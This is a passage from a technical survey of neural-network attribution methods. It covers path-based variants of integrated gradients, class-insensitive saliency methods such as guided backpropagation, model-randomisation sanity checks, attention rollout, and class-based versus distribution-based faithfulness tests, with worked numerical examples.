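Local Path Integration only partly fits this section because its paths are straight and its starting points come from the model's outputs rather than its gradients. In *Local Path Integration for Attribution* (2023), Yang, Akhtar and colleagues run every training image through the model and cluster the images by their logits. They divide each cluster further and keep one representative image from each part. To explain a new input, they find its cluster, draw 20 representatives as baselines, and compute one gradient of a class score at a random point on the line from each baseline to the input.

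Yang and colleagues want an attribution map to depend on the input only through the linear piece of the model that applies there, a property called weak dependence. In their example, a function equals $x_1 + 3x_2$ when both features are at most 1, $3x_1 + x_2$ when both are above 1, and zero otherwise. With a zero baseline, integrated gradients gives (2.5, 3.5) at the point (1.5, 1.5) and (10, 6) at (4, 4). The ranking changes although the same formula, $3x_1 + x_2$, applies at both points. Yang and colleagues call this misleading, but the first map correctly accounts for the rise from zero to 6, two thirds of which happened where $x_2$ had the steeper slope. Whether it misleads depends on whether the reader wants to explain the whole rise or only the slope at the end.

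Yang and colleagues' proof that nearby baselines solve the problem leaves out the factor $x - x'$. With it included, a baseline of (1.2, 1.4) gives the input (1.5, 1.5) scores of 0.9 and 0.1, while a baseline of (1.4, 1.2) gives 0.3 and 0.3, even though both baselines lie within the same linear piece as the input. Averaging over many baselines can even out this difference, but is not guaranteed to. The clusters are also broader than "local" suggests. Yang and colleagues use nine for one ImageNet model and seven for another, so an average cluster covers more than a hundred classes.

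The clustering is the useful part for target-free attribution. It uses all the logits together, so finding the baselines doesn't require choosing a class. The method needs a class only when it computes the gradients.

### SIGMA: no baseline, but still a class

*Self-Guided Integrated Gradient Method for Attribution* (Henry, Ruget and colleagues, 2026) describes SIGMA as using no baselines, counterfactual classes or hidden layers. The method starts at the input and lowers the model's confidence in the class it originally predicted. At each step, it adds a random pattern of equal positive and negative changes to the pixels, runs the model on the result, and does the same with the pattern reversed. It then moves the image along the pattern in whichever direction lowers the confidence, taking a larger step when the two runs differ more. It stops when the confidence falls below 1 percent, and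 it averages the maps from seven such paths.

SIGMA measures confidence as the softmax probability of the predicted class and takes the gradients of that same probability, though Henry and colleagues say logits would also work. SIGMA is therefore a predicted-class method. Henry and colleagues say it eliminates "counterfactual class selection", by which they mean selecting the second class that IG² needs. SIGMA still uses the predicted class in both the path and the output.

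Pan and colleagues had considered this kind of descent and rejected it because lowering one class gives no control over which other class rises. SIGMA's own illustration supports their objection, since paths from a single photograph of a goldfish ended in images that the model classified as a loggerhead turtle, a tiger shark or a hammerhead. Averaging over paths mixes these contrasts in random proportions.

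SIGMA's scores also differ from the path integral. If $g^{(k)}$ is the gradient at step $k$ and $f$ is the confidence, the formula is

$$\phi_i = \sum_{k=1}^{N} \frac{f(x^{(k-1)}) - f(x^{(k)})}{\sum_j g_j^{(k)}}\; g_i^{(k)}.$$

SIGMA's formula omits the distance that each pixel moved. Henry and colleagues instead rescale the whole gradient at each step so that it sums to the drop in confidence. This guarantees that the scores are complete, but it can distort them when positive and negative gradients nearly cancel. At (1, 1, 1), the gradient of A's probability is (0.498, −0.439, 0), which sums to only 0.059. Suppose a step lowers feature 1 and raises feature 2 by the same small amount, and A's probability falls by 0.01. The path integral gives the features scores of 0.0053 and 0.0047, since both movements lower A's probability. SIGMA's formula gives them 0.084 and −0.074. The two methods agree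 only when the features move by the same amount in the same direction. If the gradients sum to a negative number while the confidence falls, every score in that step takes the opposite sign to its gradient.

The table compares these methods with integrated gradients. The third column is the same all the way down.

| Method | Baseline needed | Class needed | Other classes used | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
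| Integrated gradients | Yes | Yes | No | One gradient per step |
| AGI | No | Yes | Yes, a random sample | Two gradients per step, for every sampled class |
| Boundary-based IG | No, a search finds it | Yes | Only to locate the boundary | The search, then one gradient per step |
| AttEXplore and AttEXplore++ | No | Yes | None chosen | At least one gradient per attack step |
| IG² | No, but a reference image | Yes | Yes, the reference's class | Two gradients per step |
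| Local Path Integration | No, training images serve | Yes | Only in clustering the logits | One run over the training set, then 20 gradients per input |
| SIGMA | No | Yes | None chosen | Two model runs and one gradient per step, on seven paths |

### Which axioms survive

Sundararajan and colleagues claimed that only path methods satisfy completeness, linearity, implementation invariance and the condition that an irrelevant feature scores zero. Lundstrom and colleagues showed that the claim fails if "path methods" means averages over monotone paths, on which each feature moves in only one direction. The claim rested on a cost-sharing theorem which assumes that costs never fall as demand grows and that nobody receives a negative share, and neither assumption holds for neural networks. Lundstrom and colleagues repaired the result by adding the axiom that no feature may get a negative score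 if the function never decreases on the way from baseline to input.

Lerma and Lucas had pointed out that symmetry was not enough to single out the straight line either. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn proved that integrated gradients is the only monotone path method that satisfies both symmetry and invariance to units. Invariance to units means that converting a temperature from Fahrenheit to Celsius leaves the scores unchanged.

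In both papers, a path depends on the input and the baseline but not on the function. The theorems therefore do not cover AGI and related methods, whose paths also depend on the function, and each axiom has to be checked separately for these methods.

Completeness still holds, because it holds for any path, though with finite steps it is only approximate, except in SIGMA. A feature that the function ignores still scores zero, because its gradient is zero everywhere. Implementation invariance holds if the path depends only on the model's outputs and their gradients, as in AGI. IG² can violate it because its path depends on the distance between hidden representations, which can differ between two networks that compute the same function but scale their hidden units differently.

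It is less certain that AGI satisfies the axiom about inputs that differ from the baseline in one feature. Pan and colleagues say that it does by the nature of path integration, and *Guided Integrated Gradients* (2021), whose path also depends on the model, derives the axiom from completeness. Lundstrom and colleagues point out that this derivation works for monotone paths but not in general. For example, if $F = x_1 x_2$ and the path runs from (0, 0) to (1, 0) through (0, 1) and (1, 1), the scores are (1, −1), even though feature 2 starts and ends at zero. An attack can easily raise a pixel's value and later lower it, so a pixel with the same value at both ends of the path can receive credit. In practice, an attack changes nearly every pixel, so the axiom's condition that only one feature differs is rarely met.

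Whether symmetry holds depends on how the path is built. On a single SIGMA path, a random step can move two interchangeable pixels in opposite directions, after which their gradients may differ, so their scores can be equal only on average over many paths. AGI is not invariant to units, since a fixed step of $\varepsilon$ is a larger temperature change in Celsius than in Fahrenheit.

Methods that build paths from the model's own gradients violate the linearity axiom, and *Guided Integrated Gradients* does not claim to satisfy it. Suppose each class gets its own map, computed along a path that lowers that class's probability. If all the maps used one common path, they would add up to zero for every feature, because the class probabilities always sum to one. Maps computed along separate paths cannot cancel this way, because the attributions in each map have a positive sum. The map of a sum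 is therefore no longer the sum of the maps.

A lemma by Lundstrom and colleagues leads to the same conclusion. If a method is linear and gives irrelevant features a score of zero, then a feature's score depends only on the two end points and on the derivative for that feature. When the model shapes the path, the score also depends on the derivatives for all the other features.

Label-free attribution relies on linearity to replace one map per output with a single run. When the model's gradients determine the path, that run gives the same result as the separate maps only if every output uses the same path.

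### Integrating entropy or a weighted sum

In the table, we keep AGI's path from (1, 0, 1) towards B and change only the output. The last row uses the label-free weighting, in which each class's weight is its probability at the input.

| Output integrated | Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Feature 3 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of A | 0.224 | 0.141 | 0 | 0.365 |
| Entropy | −0.250 | −0.102 | 0 | −0.352 |
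| Weighted sum of probabilities | 0.152 | 0.096 | 0 | 0.248 |

Each row takes the same amount of computation. The entropy scores are negative because both the high value of feature 1 and the low value of feature 2 make the model more certain than it is at the boundary. The weighted map is 0.680 times the map for A. B and C are equally likely at this input, so their equal weights add only a constant.

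This exchange makes the output target-free, but the path still leads away from the predicted class. For AGI this remaining dependence is mild. If the algorithm runs over all the classes, nobody needs to specify the predicted one, because the path towards it stops before the first step. At the tied input (1, 1, 1), the entropy map is (−0.107, −0.107, 0) whether the software breaks the tie in favour of A or B, whereas the ordinary AGI map reverses when the tie-break changes. However, running over all the classes would take a lot of computation for ImageNet and would be impractical for a language model.

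Local Path Integration is easier to convert because its baselines don't require a chosen class. Another option is to attack the whole prediction instead of one class, by moving the input to increase the KL divergence from the original prediction. The gradient of that divergence is zero at the starting point, so the first step would have to follow the leading eigenvector of the Fisher matrix, and a fair map would average the paths in both directions along it. SIGMA is the least suitable because it lowers the same quantity that it explains, so replacing confidence with entropy would also change its path.

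The path's end point matters more when explaining entropy than when explaining a class score. AGI stops its attack as soon as another class scores highest, when the top two classes are nearly tied and entropy is usually high. An attribution map computed from that end point explains why the model is confident at the input. To explain what makes the model uncertain, the attack would have to continue well past the decision boundary, until the model is confident again.

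The closest tested method to integrating entropy along an AGI path is that of Perez and colleagues, who integrated entropy along a generative path. Yang and colleagues report results only for class scores, as do Henry and colleagues. A test of entropy on an AGI path should also integrate the predicted class's probability along the same path, to separate the effect of the choice of output from the effect of the path.

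## Methods that ignore the class unintentionally

Some attribution methods accept a target class but return nearly the same map whichever class the user chooses. Nie, Zhang and Patel (2018), in *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations*, gave the image classifier VGG-16 a photograph of a tabby cat and made maps for the top class and several randomly chosen classes. The plain gradient changed greatly from class to class. The maps from guided backpropagation and DeconvNet were much cleaner but hardly changed. A map that doesn't depend on the chosen class may have little to do with the prediction, even though it may look like an explanation of the whole prediction.

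### Discarding negative signals

Both methods are variations on the plain gradient, and differ from it only in how the backward pass treats ReLU units. Let $y$ be a unit's input on the forward pass and $R$ the signal that reaches it from the layer above on the way back. Nielsen, Dera and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Explainability*, describe the three rules:

- The plain gradient passes $R$ on if $y$ is positive.
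- DeconvNet passes $R$ on if $R$ itself is positive, whatever $y$ was.
- Guided backpropagation passes $R$ on only if both are positive.

A negative $R$ means that raising the unit would lower the target's score. Discarding it removes evidence against the class, and also removes corrections that the true gradient needs. To see this, we can rewrite the three-class example with hidden units $u_1 = \mathrm{ReLU}(2x_1 + x_2)$, $u_2 = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 + 2x_2)$ and $u_3 = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_3)$:

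$$z_A = \tfrac43 u_1 - \tfrac23 u_2 + u_3, \qquad z_B = -\tfrac23 u_1 + \tfrac43 u_2 + u_3, \qquad z_C = u_3.$$

For non-negative features, the logits are the same as before, and the gradients at (1, 1, 1) are still (2, 0, 1) for A and (0, 2, 1) for B. Guided backpropagation drops the two negative weights and gives (2.667, 1.333, 1) for A and (1.333, 2.667, 1) for B. Feature 2 now gets credit for A, although logit A doesn't depend on it. The correlation between the two maps rises from −1 to −0.14. The map also depends on how the network is wired, which violates implementation invariance.

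With many hidden units, the overlap can become almost complete. Nie and colleagues analyse a network with one convolutional layer and random weights. Each unit compares a small patch of the image with a pattern of weights, called a filter, and fires if the two are similar enough. The filters of the units that fire on a patch therefore resemble it on average. Guided backpropagation adds these filters with positive weights only, so they can't cancel, and the sum approximates the patch. Combining the patches reproduces the image. A different target class selects a different set of filters, but with enough filters the average is the same. The plain gradient adds the filters with weights of both signs, which in a random network produces noise.

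This works because the patches are small. Nie and colleagues estimate that about a thousand filters are enough to keep the error below 0.1 when each filter covers three by three pixels in three colours. DeconvNet also includes filters that did not fire, so on its own it produces noise as well. It recovers the image only in networks with max-pooling, which keeps the largest value in each small neighbourhood. The backward pass then sends signals only to the units that held those values, and these units had usually fired.

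The proof covers random networks, and Nie and colleagues note that it doesn't carry over directly to trained ones, whose filters have structure. But the maps look similar in practice. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) compared several methods with an edge detector, which marks outlines in an image without using any model. Guided backpropagation and its variants produced the maps most similar to the edge detector's output.

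### Positive aggregation

Signs can also disappear when a method combines the channels of a single layer. Each channel $A^k$ of a convolutional layer is a coarse map of where some pattern occurs in the image. Grad-CAM computes

$$\mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k w_k A^k\Big),$$

where $w_k$ is the average gradient of the target's score over channel $k$. Channels that count against the class get negative weights and cancel part of what the others highlight.

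In *Rethinking Positive Aggregation and Propagation of Gradients in Gradient-based Saliency Methods*, Khakzar, Baselizadeh and Navab (2020) changed Grad-CAM by taking absolute values before the sum. In VGG-16's last convolutional layer, this raised the correlation between the maps for the most and least likely classes from 0.03 to 0.69. In earlier layers, the modified method's correlations were 0.94 to 0.99. Grad-CAM++ and FullGrad, whose standard definitions discard signs in a similar way, had correlations of 0.37 and 0.48.

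Khakzar and colleagues also tested methods that discard negative signals during the backward pass, and compared each with a version that keeps them. Keeping the negative signals lowered the correlation from 0.99 to 0.72 for RectGrad, a stricter variant of guided backpropagation, and from 0.99 to 0.59 for layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which divides the output score among the units of each layer in turn. Guided backpropagation with negative signals restored is the gradient, which had a correlation of 0.44. These comparisons are good evidence that discarding negative signals causes the problem, since little else differs within each pair.

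The activations also seem to matter for aggregation. When Khakzar and colleagues summed positive gradients in the last layer without multiplying them by activations, the correlation was only 0.29. The activations $A^k$ are the same for every class, so they make all the maps more alike if no channel can subtract from the map. Summing absolute scores across classes also loses the direction of the evidence, but only after the method has computed each class's map correctly.

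### Measuring class sensitivity

Rebuffi, Fong and colleagues (2020) introduced the correlation test in *There and Back Again*. They correlated the maps for the classes that the model ranked most and least likely. The least likely class is usually absent from the image, so they expected its map to be uninformative and the correlation to be near zero. On 1,000 ImageNet photographs with VGG-16, the correlation was close to 1 at every layer for guided backpropagation and for excitation backpropagation, which is equivalent to the positive-only form of LRP.

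The table gives results from two later studies. Khakzar and colleagues (middle column) compared the edge patterns of the maps, using VGG-16 on PASCAL VOC photographs. Li, Bai and colleagues (last column; *Quantitative Evaluations on Saliency Methods*, 2020) averaged the ordinary correlation over VGG-16 and ResNet50 and over PASCAL VOC and COCO photographs.

| Method | VGG-16 | VGG-16 and ResNet50 |
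|---|---|---|
| Guided backpropagation | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| LRP, positive only | 0.99 | not tested |
| Integrated gradients | not tested | 0.516 |
| Plain gradient | 0.44 | 0.461 |
| Contrastive excitation backpropagation | not tested | 0.226 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.03 | 0.013 |
| Occlusion | not tested | −0.099 |
| RISE | not tested | −0.239 |

Occlusion and RISE both hide parts of the image and record the target's score. Li and colleagues observed that the two methods' maps for the two classes tended to highlight complementary regions.

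Khakzar and colleagues checked the result with photographs that contained several kinds of object. They made a map for each object's class and counted how often the highest-scoring pixel fell on that object. They then repeated the count using the top class's map for every object. Grad-CAM's accuracy fell from 74.1 to 48.9 percent, as expected if its maps follow the class. Guided backpropagation's accuracy barely changed, from 48.7 to 47.5 percent.

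Intermediate correlations are harder to interpret because they depend on choices unrelated to the prediction, such as whether the maps keep their signs. With two classes, the same method's maps for the two probabilities have a correlation of −1 with signs and +1 without. Rebuffi and colleagues found negative correlations for methods that add up signed contributions, including a version of the plain gradient.

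A contribution shared by all the logits can also make their maps correlate. In the three-class example, the logit maps for A and C are (2, 0, 1) and (0, 0, 1), and their correlation is zero. If feature 3 raised every logit by 10 instead of 1, the correlation would be 0.98, but no prediction would change. A high correlation between logit maps can therefore result from the choice of output as much as from a fault in the method.

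The average distance between the maps for two classes can also hide opposite failures on individual images. In *Mutual Information Preserving Back-propagation*, Deng, Zou and colleagues (2021) measured this distance for two fixed classes on 1,000 ImageNet images. It was small for DeconvNet and guided backpropagation, much larger for plain gradients, and in between for deep Taylor decomposition. But on individual images, deep Taylor decomposition's two maps were either almost identical or one was entirely blank because the logit for that class was negative. Deng and colleagues concluded that the method was not sensitive to the class.

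### The CASE test

Comparing the maps for the most and least likely classes is an easy test. A user is more likely to want to know why the model ranked its top class above the second. *CASE* (Williamson, Ji and Dwyer, 2025) therefore compared the maps for the top two classes. It measured the overlap between the highest-scoring 5 percent of pixels in each map and used a Wilcoxon signed-rank test to check whether the median overlap was below 50 percent.

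They tested five methods from the Grad-CAM family on four ImageNet classifiers. In 10 of the 20 combinations, they could not conclude that the overlap was below 50 percent. Grad-CAM failed on ConvNeXt, ResNet and VGG but passed on DenseNet. The threshold is lenient, since two random selections of 5 percent of the pixels would overlap by only about 5 percent, so a method can pass even when its maps have much in common.

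On DenseNet, all five methods passed when they used the last convolutional layer, where fewer than 20 channels were active for a typical class. When Williamson and colleagues switched to the network's final normalisation layer, where nearly all channels were active, only Score-CAM still passed. The test result therefore depends on the network and the layer as well as the method.

Their own method, CASE, starts from the gradient $\gamma_u$ of the target class $u$ and removes the part that points in the same direction as $\bar\gamma$, the average gradient of the three classes that the model most often confuses with $u$:

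$$\gamma_u^{\perp} = \gamma_u - \frac{\langle \gamma_u, \bar\gamma\rangle}{\|\bar\gamma\|^2}\,\bar\gamma.$$

It then uses the result in place of the gradient in a Grad-CAM-type map. CASE passed on all four networks, as expected of a method that removes what similar classes share. But it doesn't fully remove the shared part of the logits. For the input gradients of the three-class example, with B and C as the contrast, the formula gives (2, −0.5, 0.5) for A. Feature 3 keeps half its credit, whereas subtracting the whole average would give it zero.

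### When similar maps are correct

Two classes can depend on the same part of an image. If a model gives similar scores to two breeds of terrier, the evidence for both is on the dog, and a faithful method should highlight the dog for each breed. This probably partly explains why Grad-CAM's maps for the most and least likely classes have near-zero correlation, while the method shows failures on the CASE test, where the two classes are often similar.

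CASE's own results support this reply. When Williamson and colleagues removed the 5 percent of pixels that each method ranked highest on VGG, the model's confidence fell by 0.132 for CASE, 0.147 for Score-CAM and 0.154 for LayerCAM, although the other two methods had failed the overlap test on that network. Williamson and colleagues suggest that regions shared between classes can affect confidence more than those that distinguish a class.

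The reply applies even to the least likely class. A dog in the image is evidence for "terrier" and against "spider", so an unsigned map could correctly highlight the dog for both classes. Li and colleagues treat a low correlation as necessary but not sufficient for a good method, but it isn't always necessary, because the same evidence can matter to both classes.

Guided backpropagation produces similar maps for different classes even when the classes don't share evidence. In a random network, the true gradients of two logits are unrelated noise, but guided backpropagation returns the image for both.

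### Randomising the model

A target-free method would score 1 on any of these tests, because it makes only one map. That map must still depend on what the model has learned, and Adebayo and colleagues designed a test for this. They make a map for a trained network, replace the weights of the output layer with random ones and make the map again. They then randomise the next layer down, and continue until no trained weights are left. At each step they measure how similar the new map is to the original. If the map stays the same, it cannot explain anything that depends on training.

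An edge detector fails this test because it never uses the network. Guided backpropagation also failed because its maps hardly changed even when all the weights were random. Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed. Khakzar and colleagues found that RectGrad and positive-only LRP were as insensitive as guided backpropagation, but that versions that kept the negative signals did respond.

The rank correlation between signed integrated-gradients maps fell to zero almost as soon as Adebayo and colleagues randomised the top layers. The correlation between the maps' absolute values stayed much higher, and the outline of a bird remained visible after they had randomised several blocks of layers. The outline comes from the factor $x_i - x'_i$ in the integrated-gradients formula, and this factor doesn't depend on the model.

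A map of the whole predicted distribution should pass a test of whether it depends on the model. Swapping the roles of features 1 and 3 in the three-class example changes the diagonal of the Fisher matrix from (0.996, 0.996, 0) to (0, 0.996, 0.996), whereas an edge detector would return the same map for both models. But target-free maps often have no signs, and in integrated-gradients maps the signs changed most. Adding up absolute integrated-gradients scores over all classes would probably leave the same outline of the bird. Fisher scores aren't multiplied by the input, so they should change more clearly with the model.

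For an encoder, the randomisation test has to start at the representation layer. Label-free attribution explains that layer, so randomising a classifier on top of it should not change the attribution map.

The methods that Adebayo and colleagues tested explain a chosen class, so their results are less direct evidence about target-free methods. The most direct evidence is Crabbé and van der Schaar's comparison of encoders trained for different tasks. The label-free maps differed considerably between encoders, whereas an edge detector would give the same map for all of them. The main experiments on Fisher Scope, SHAP-KL and entropy attribution instead removed or blurred features, which doesn't settle whether the maps depend on the network. Guided backpropagation did better than integrated gradients on an insertion test by Li and colleagues, at 0.384 against 0.286.

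*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) argues that the result of the randomisation test depends on the data. If an image contains a single object, a trained model and a random one may both produce maps that highlight it. The paper put two objects in each image, such as a digit and a shape, and trained one model to recognise the digit and another to recognise the shape. Guided backpropagation and the plain gradient both passed this version of the test. A method that recovers the image in a random network may therefore still follow the relevant object in a trained one. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) reports that the outcome also depends on how the random weights are drawn, and that methods that do not modify the gradients responded to randomisation.

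### Attention rollout

Attention rollout applies to transformers, in which each layer updates a token by mixing in information from other tokens. The attention weights give the proportions of the mixture. Rollout averages the weights over the layer's parallel attention heads to get a matrix $A^{(l)}$, adds the identity matrix $I$ to represent the part of each token that the layer passes on unchanged, and multiplies the layers together:

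$$R = \hat A^{(L)} \cdots \hat A^{(2)} \hat A^{(1)}, \qquad \hat A^{(l)} = \tfrac12\big(A^{(l)} + I\big).$$

The attribution map is the row of $R$ for the position from which the model makes its prediction. The formula contains no output term, so rollout needs no target.

Rollout depends on what the model has learned, unlike an edge detector, because its attention weights come from training. But randomising the output layer, the first step of the test by Adebayo and colleagues, leaves the map unchanged. If a layer that names animals were replaced with one that separates indoor from outdoor scenes, rollout would give the same map for both predictions on the same image. Other transformer maps can respond to randomisation. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) reports that the maps of HiT, a vision transformer designed to show which image patches it uses, changed greatly when its weights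 were randomised.

Rollout also leaves out what each token contributes. Suppose a model has one token for each feature of the three-class example and gives them attention weights of 0.25, 0.25 and 0.5. Rollout then ranks feature 3 first, although that feature has no effect on the prediction.

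## Testing faithfulness with and without a target

Removing feature 3 in that last example would expose attention rollout's mistake, because no probability would change. But most removal tests record only one class's score, so their results depend partly on whether a map was made for that class.

### What a class-based test rewards

In the three-class example, removing feature 2 from the input (1, 1, 1) raises the probability of A from 0.468 to 0.787, so feature 2 is evidence against A. A deletion test that tracks A gives a worse score to any map that ranks feature 2 highly, because removing highly ranked features should lower A's probability. Ranking feature 2 highly improves the score in a test that tracks the whole prediction, because removing it produces a KL divergence of 0.418 from the original prediction, as large as for removing feature 1.

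The standard faithfulness test measures the probability or logit of the class that the model predicted for the original input, and keeps measuring that same class as the input changes (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026, *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*). Williamson and colleagues used this kind of test when they removed the top 5 percent of pixels.

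Two common measures test the features with the highest scores. Comprehensiveness is the drop in the class's probability when those features are removed, so higher is better. Sufficiency is the drop when only those features are kept, so lower is better. Keeping only feature 1 gives a sufficiency of 0.468 − 0.787 = −0.319 for class A, which is better than the complete input's score of zero. A selection can therefore score better by making the model more confident than it is on the complete input. If sufficiency used the KL divergence instead, feature 1 would score 0.418, and no selection could beat the complete input.

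A third measure, infidelity, checks the size of the scores as well as their order. It changes the input by a random amount $I$ and compares the change in the model's score $s$ with the change that the attributions $\phi$ imply:

$$\mathbb{E}_I\Big[\big(\phi^\top I - [s(x) - s(x - I)]\big)^2\Big].$$

Shanklin and colleagues prove that any two of these three measures can rank a pair of maps in opposite orders. They argue that the right measure depends on which claim about the model the map is used to support. For example, the claim that feature 2 lowers the probability of A needs a different test from the claim that feature 2 affects the prediction.

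Some evaluations also measure how closely the attributions sum to the change in the output. Sarpong and Commey point out that complete methods pass this test trivially. Integrated gradients would therefore beat Fisher scores on this measure even if both ranked the features identically.

### Tracking the whole prediction

A target-free test can remove features in the same way and record something else after the $k$-th removal:

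$$D_k = \mathrm{KL}\big(p(x^{(0)})\,\|\,p(x^{(k)})\big) \qquad\text{or}\qquad R_k = \|h(x^{(0)}) - h(x^{(k)})\|,$$

where $p$ is the predicted distribution and $h$ is a hidden representation. Large values are good in a deletion test and small ones in an insertion test.

The table shows the results of class-based and KL-based tests on two maps of the three-class example. The integrated-gradients map for A's probability ranks the features 1, 3, 2. The SHAP-KL map ties features 1 and 2, so its results are averages over both ways of breaking the tie. Each result is an average over the starting point and the three steps that follow.

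| Test | Map for A | SHAP-KL map |
|---|---|---|
| Deletion, fall in probability of A (higher is better) | 0.215 | 0.073 |
| Insertion, probability of A (higher is better) | 0.594 | 0.429 |
| Deletion, KL divergence (higher is better) | 0.262 | 0.211 |
| Insertion, KL divergence (lower is better) | 0.262 | 0.158 |

The map for A scores best on both tests on A, as expected, but it also scores best on the KL deletion test. Removing feature 1 upsets the balance between A and B, and then removing feature 2 restores it, so the divergence falls from 0.418 to 0.213. The map for A avoids this drop because it ranks feature 2 last. A test that tracks the distribution therefore doesn't always give the best score to the map that explains the distribution.

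Removing one feature at a time avoids this complication and shows the two biases more clearly. The map for A has a correlation of 0.998 with the falls in A's probability but only 0.09 with the KL divergences. For the SHAP-KL map, the correlations are 0.04 and 1.

A distribution-based test is biased because it doesn't measure whether a map identifies which class a feature supports. A signed class map scores worse on this test because it ranks strong evidence against its class below features that have no effect. Ranking by absolute value fixes the order, and the map for A then matches SHAP-KL's 0.158 on KL insertion. But a map with every sign reversed would get the same score, even though it would be badly wrong about A.

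The two kinds of test disagree less when the model is confident. If one class $t$ has nearly all the probability, then $\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q) \approx -\log q_t$, where $q$ is the new prediction. Both tests then track the probability of class $t$, although on different scales. A benchmark of easy photographs can therefore reveal little about how the tests differ.

A test that follows the true label can also measure the distribution without appearing to. The inclusion curves of Jethani and colleagues track the log-probability of the correct label. For inputs whose labels follow the distribution $F$, the average is

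$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim F}[\log q(y)] = -H(F) - \mathrm{KL}(F\,\|\,q),$$

and the entropy $H(F)$ doesn't depend on the map. Averaged over many patients, the curve therefore measures a divergence, which explains why the best possible map for it is distribution-aware. A test that follows the predicted class has no such property.

Representation shift, which Crabbé and van der Schaar used for encoders, has a different bias because it counts changes that the rest of the network ignores. If the example's three logits are the representation, removing feature 1 moves it by a distance of 2 and removing feature 3 moves it by 1.73, although feature 3 never affects the prediction. This test would therefore not penalize label-free attribution on logits for giving feature 3 so much credit.

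### Integrated gradients against other paths

Two recent comparisons of path methods on images use class-based tests. *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compares ten methods on three image datasets and three networks. Its main measure, DiffID, is the area under the insertion curve minus the area under the deletion curve. For integrated gradients with ResNet18 on Oxford-IIIT Pet, a dataset of 37 cat and dog breeds, DiffID is 0.519 − 0.140 = 0.379. The table gives DiffID for six of the methods.

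| Method | Pets, ResNet18 | Flowers, ResNet18 | ImageNet, ResNet18 | ImageNet, VGG16 | ImageNet, InceptionV3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 0.379 | 0.177 | 0.159 | 0.240 | 0.192 |
| AGI | 0.279 | 0.014 | 0.164 | 0.226 | 0.217 |
| IG² | 0.382 | 0.019 | 0.182 | 0.305 | 0.257 |
| Guided IG | 0.363 | 0.189 | 0.251 | 0.281 | 0.303 |
| Blur IG | 0.546 | 0.263 | 0.312 | 0.326 | 0.347 |
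| Spectral IG | 0.521 | 0.253 | 0.342 | 0.374 | 0.378 |

Spectral IG, the researchers' own method, starts from a black image and adds the broad structure of the photograph before the fine detail. It had the highest DiffID in seven of the nine combinations of dataset and network. Blur IG had a higher DiffID than integrated gradients in eight. Neither method uses the model's gradients to choose its path. AGI does, and beat integrated gradients in only two combinations. On the flower images with ResNet18, AGI's insertion and deletion scores were almost equal, so its ranking was close to useless there.

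This is evidence against the idea that a path built from the model's gradients is automatically more faithful. However, the comparison is not quite fair to AGI and IG², because Kim and colleagues ran AGI for 15 iterations, following its published code, while most other methods had 200 steps, and they gave IG² random reference images. They also warn that the mathematical argument for their own path does not show that its maps are faithful.

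*Attribution via Distributional Paths for Information Revelation* (Murphy and Shrestha, 2026) replaces the points along the path with probability distributions. For an image, its method, Reveal-IG, starts with pure noise and gradually concentrates it around the real pixel values. At each stage it averages the model's output over noisy samples and divides the change in this average among the pixels. The distributions are over inputs, and the output is still the logit of one class, so Reveal-IG is not target-free.

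Their tests on 1,000 ImageNet photographs report signed and unsigned rankings separately. The unsigned ranking uses absolute scores. The signed ranking sets negative scores to zero, so a map gets credit only for locating evidence for the class. Each cell shows the insertion score minus the deletion score, measured on the class's logit.

| Method | ResNet-50, unsigned | ResNet-50, signed | ViT-B/16, unsigned | ViT-B/16, signed |
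|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 0.080 | 0.076 | 0.164 | 0.209 |
| Guided IG | 0.133 | 0.104 | 0.225 | 0.243 |
| Blur IG | 0.199 | 0.085 | 0.366 | 0.269 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.165 | 0.020 | 0.326 | 0.053 |
| Reveal-IG | 0.196 | 0.234 | 0.377 | 0.495 |

On ResNet-50, Blur IG does slightly better than Reveal-IG on the unsigned ranking but much worse on the signed one. SmoothGrad finds influential pixels but almost completely fails to identify the direction of their effect. Blur IG's unsigned result may be partly due to the test, which fills removed pixels from a blurred copy of the image, much like the images on Blur IG's path.

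Fisher scores and other unsigned maps can be compared fairly with class maps only on the unsigned ranking, because a comparison with signed results would mostly measure their lack of signs. An unsigned map isn't necessarily worse, though, because signs can be wrong. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) applied integrated gradients to 116 features from a sparse autoencoder, a network that splits a model's hidden state into simpler parts. In the linear version of the experiment, the attributions' correlation with the effect of changing the features was 0.256 on a test of importance, but on a test of direction it was −0.054, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

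Murphy and Shrestha also tested models that predict a single number, which don't require choosing a target class. The measures still ranked the methods differently. On California house prices, SmoothGrad did better than integrated gradients on comprehensiveness (1.399 against 1.011, where higher is better) but worse on sufficiency (0.905 against 0.534, where lower is better). Evaluating attribution maps therefore requires deciding what makes a map good, even when there is no target to choose.

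### Unfamiliar inputs

In all these tests, the output may change merely because the damaged input is unlike the training data, an objection raised by Sundararajan and colleagues. Yang and colleagues describe a dilemma in which removing features changes the kind of input the model receives, while retraining the model on damaged inputs changes the model.

Kim and colleagues also used ROAR (RemOve And Retrain). They removed the highest-scoring pixels from CIFAR-10 images, trained a new network on the altered images and measured its accuracy. With half the pixels removed, accuracy fell to about 30 percent for Spectral IG, the largest drop of any method they tried. But the new network can learn to use evidence that the original ignored. If two parts of an image identify the object equally well and the original network used only one, removing that part may barely affect the new network, and a correct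 map would get a poor score.

DiffID avoids retraining. If the filler lowers the model's confidence by a similar amount in both tests, subtracting one curve from the other cancels that drop, but not effects that depend on where the gaps are. The outline of a removed region can reveal the class, and another test, ROAD, is designed to prevent this by filling the gaps differently. Spectral IG ranked first and Blur IG second on ROAD for all three ImageNet networks, so their lead doesn't seem to depend on outlines revealing the class.

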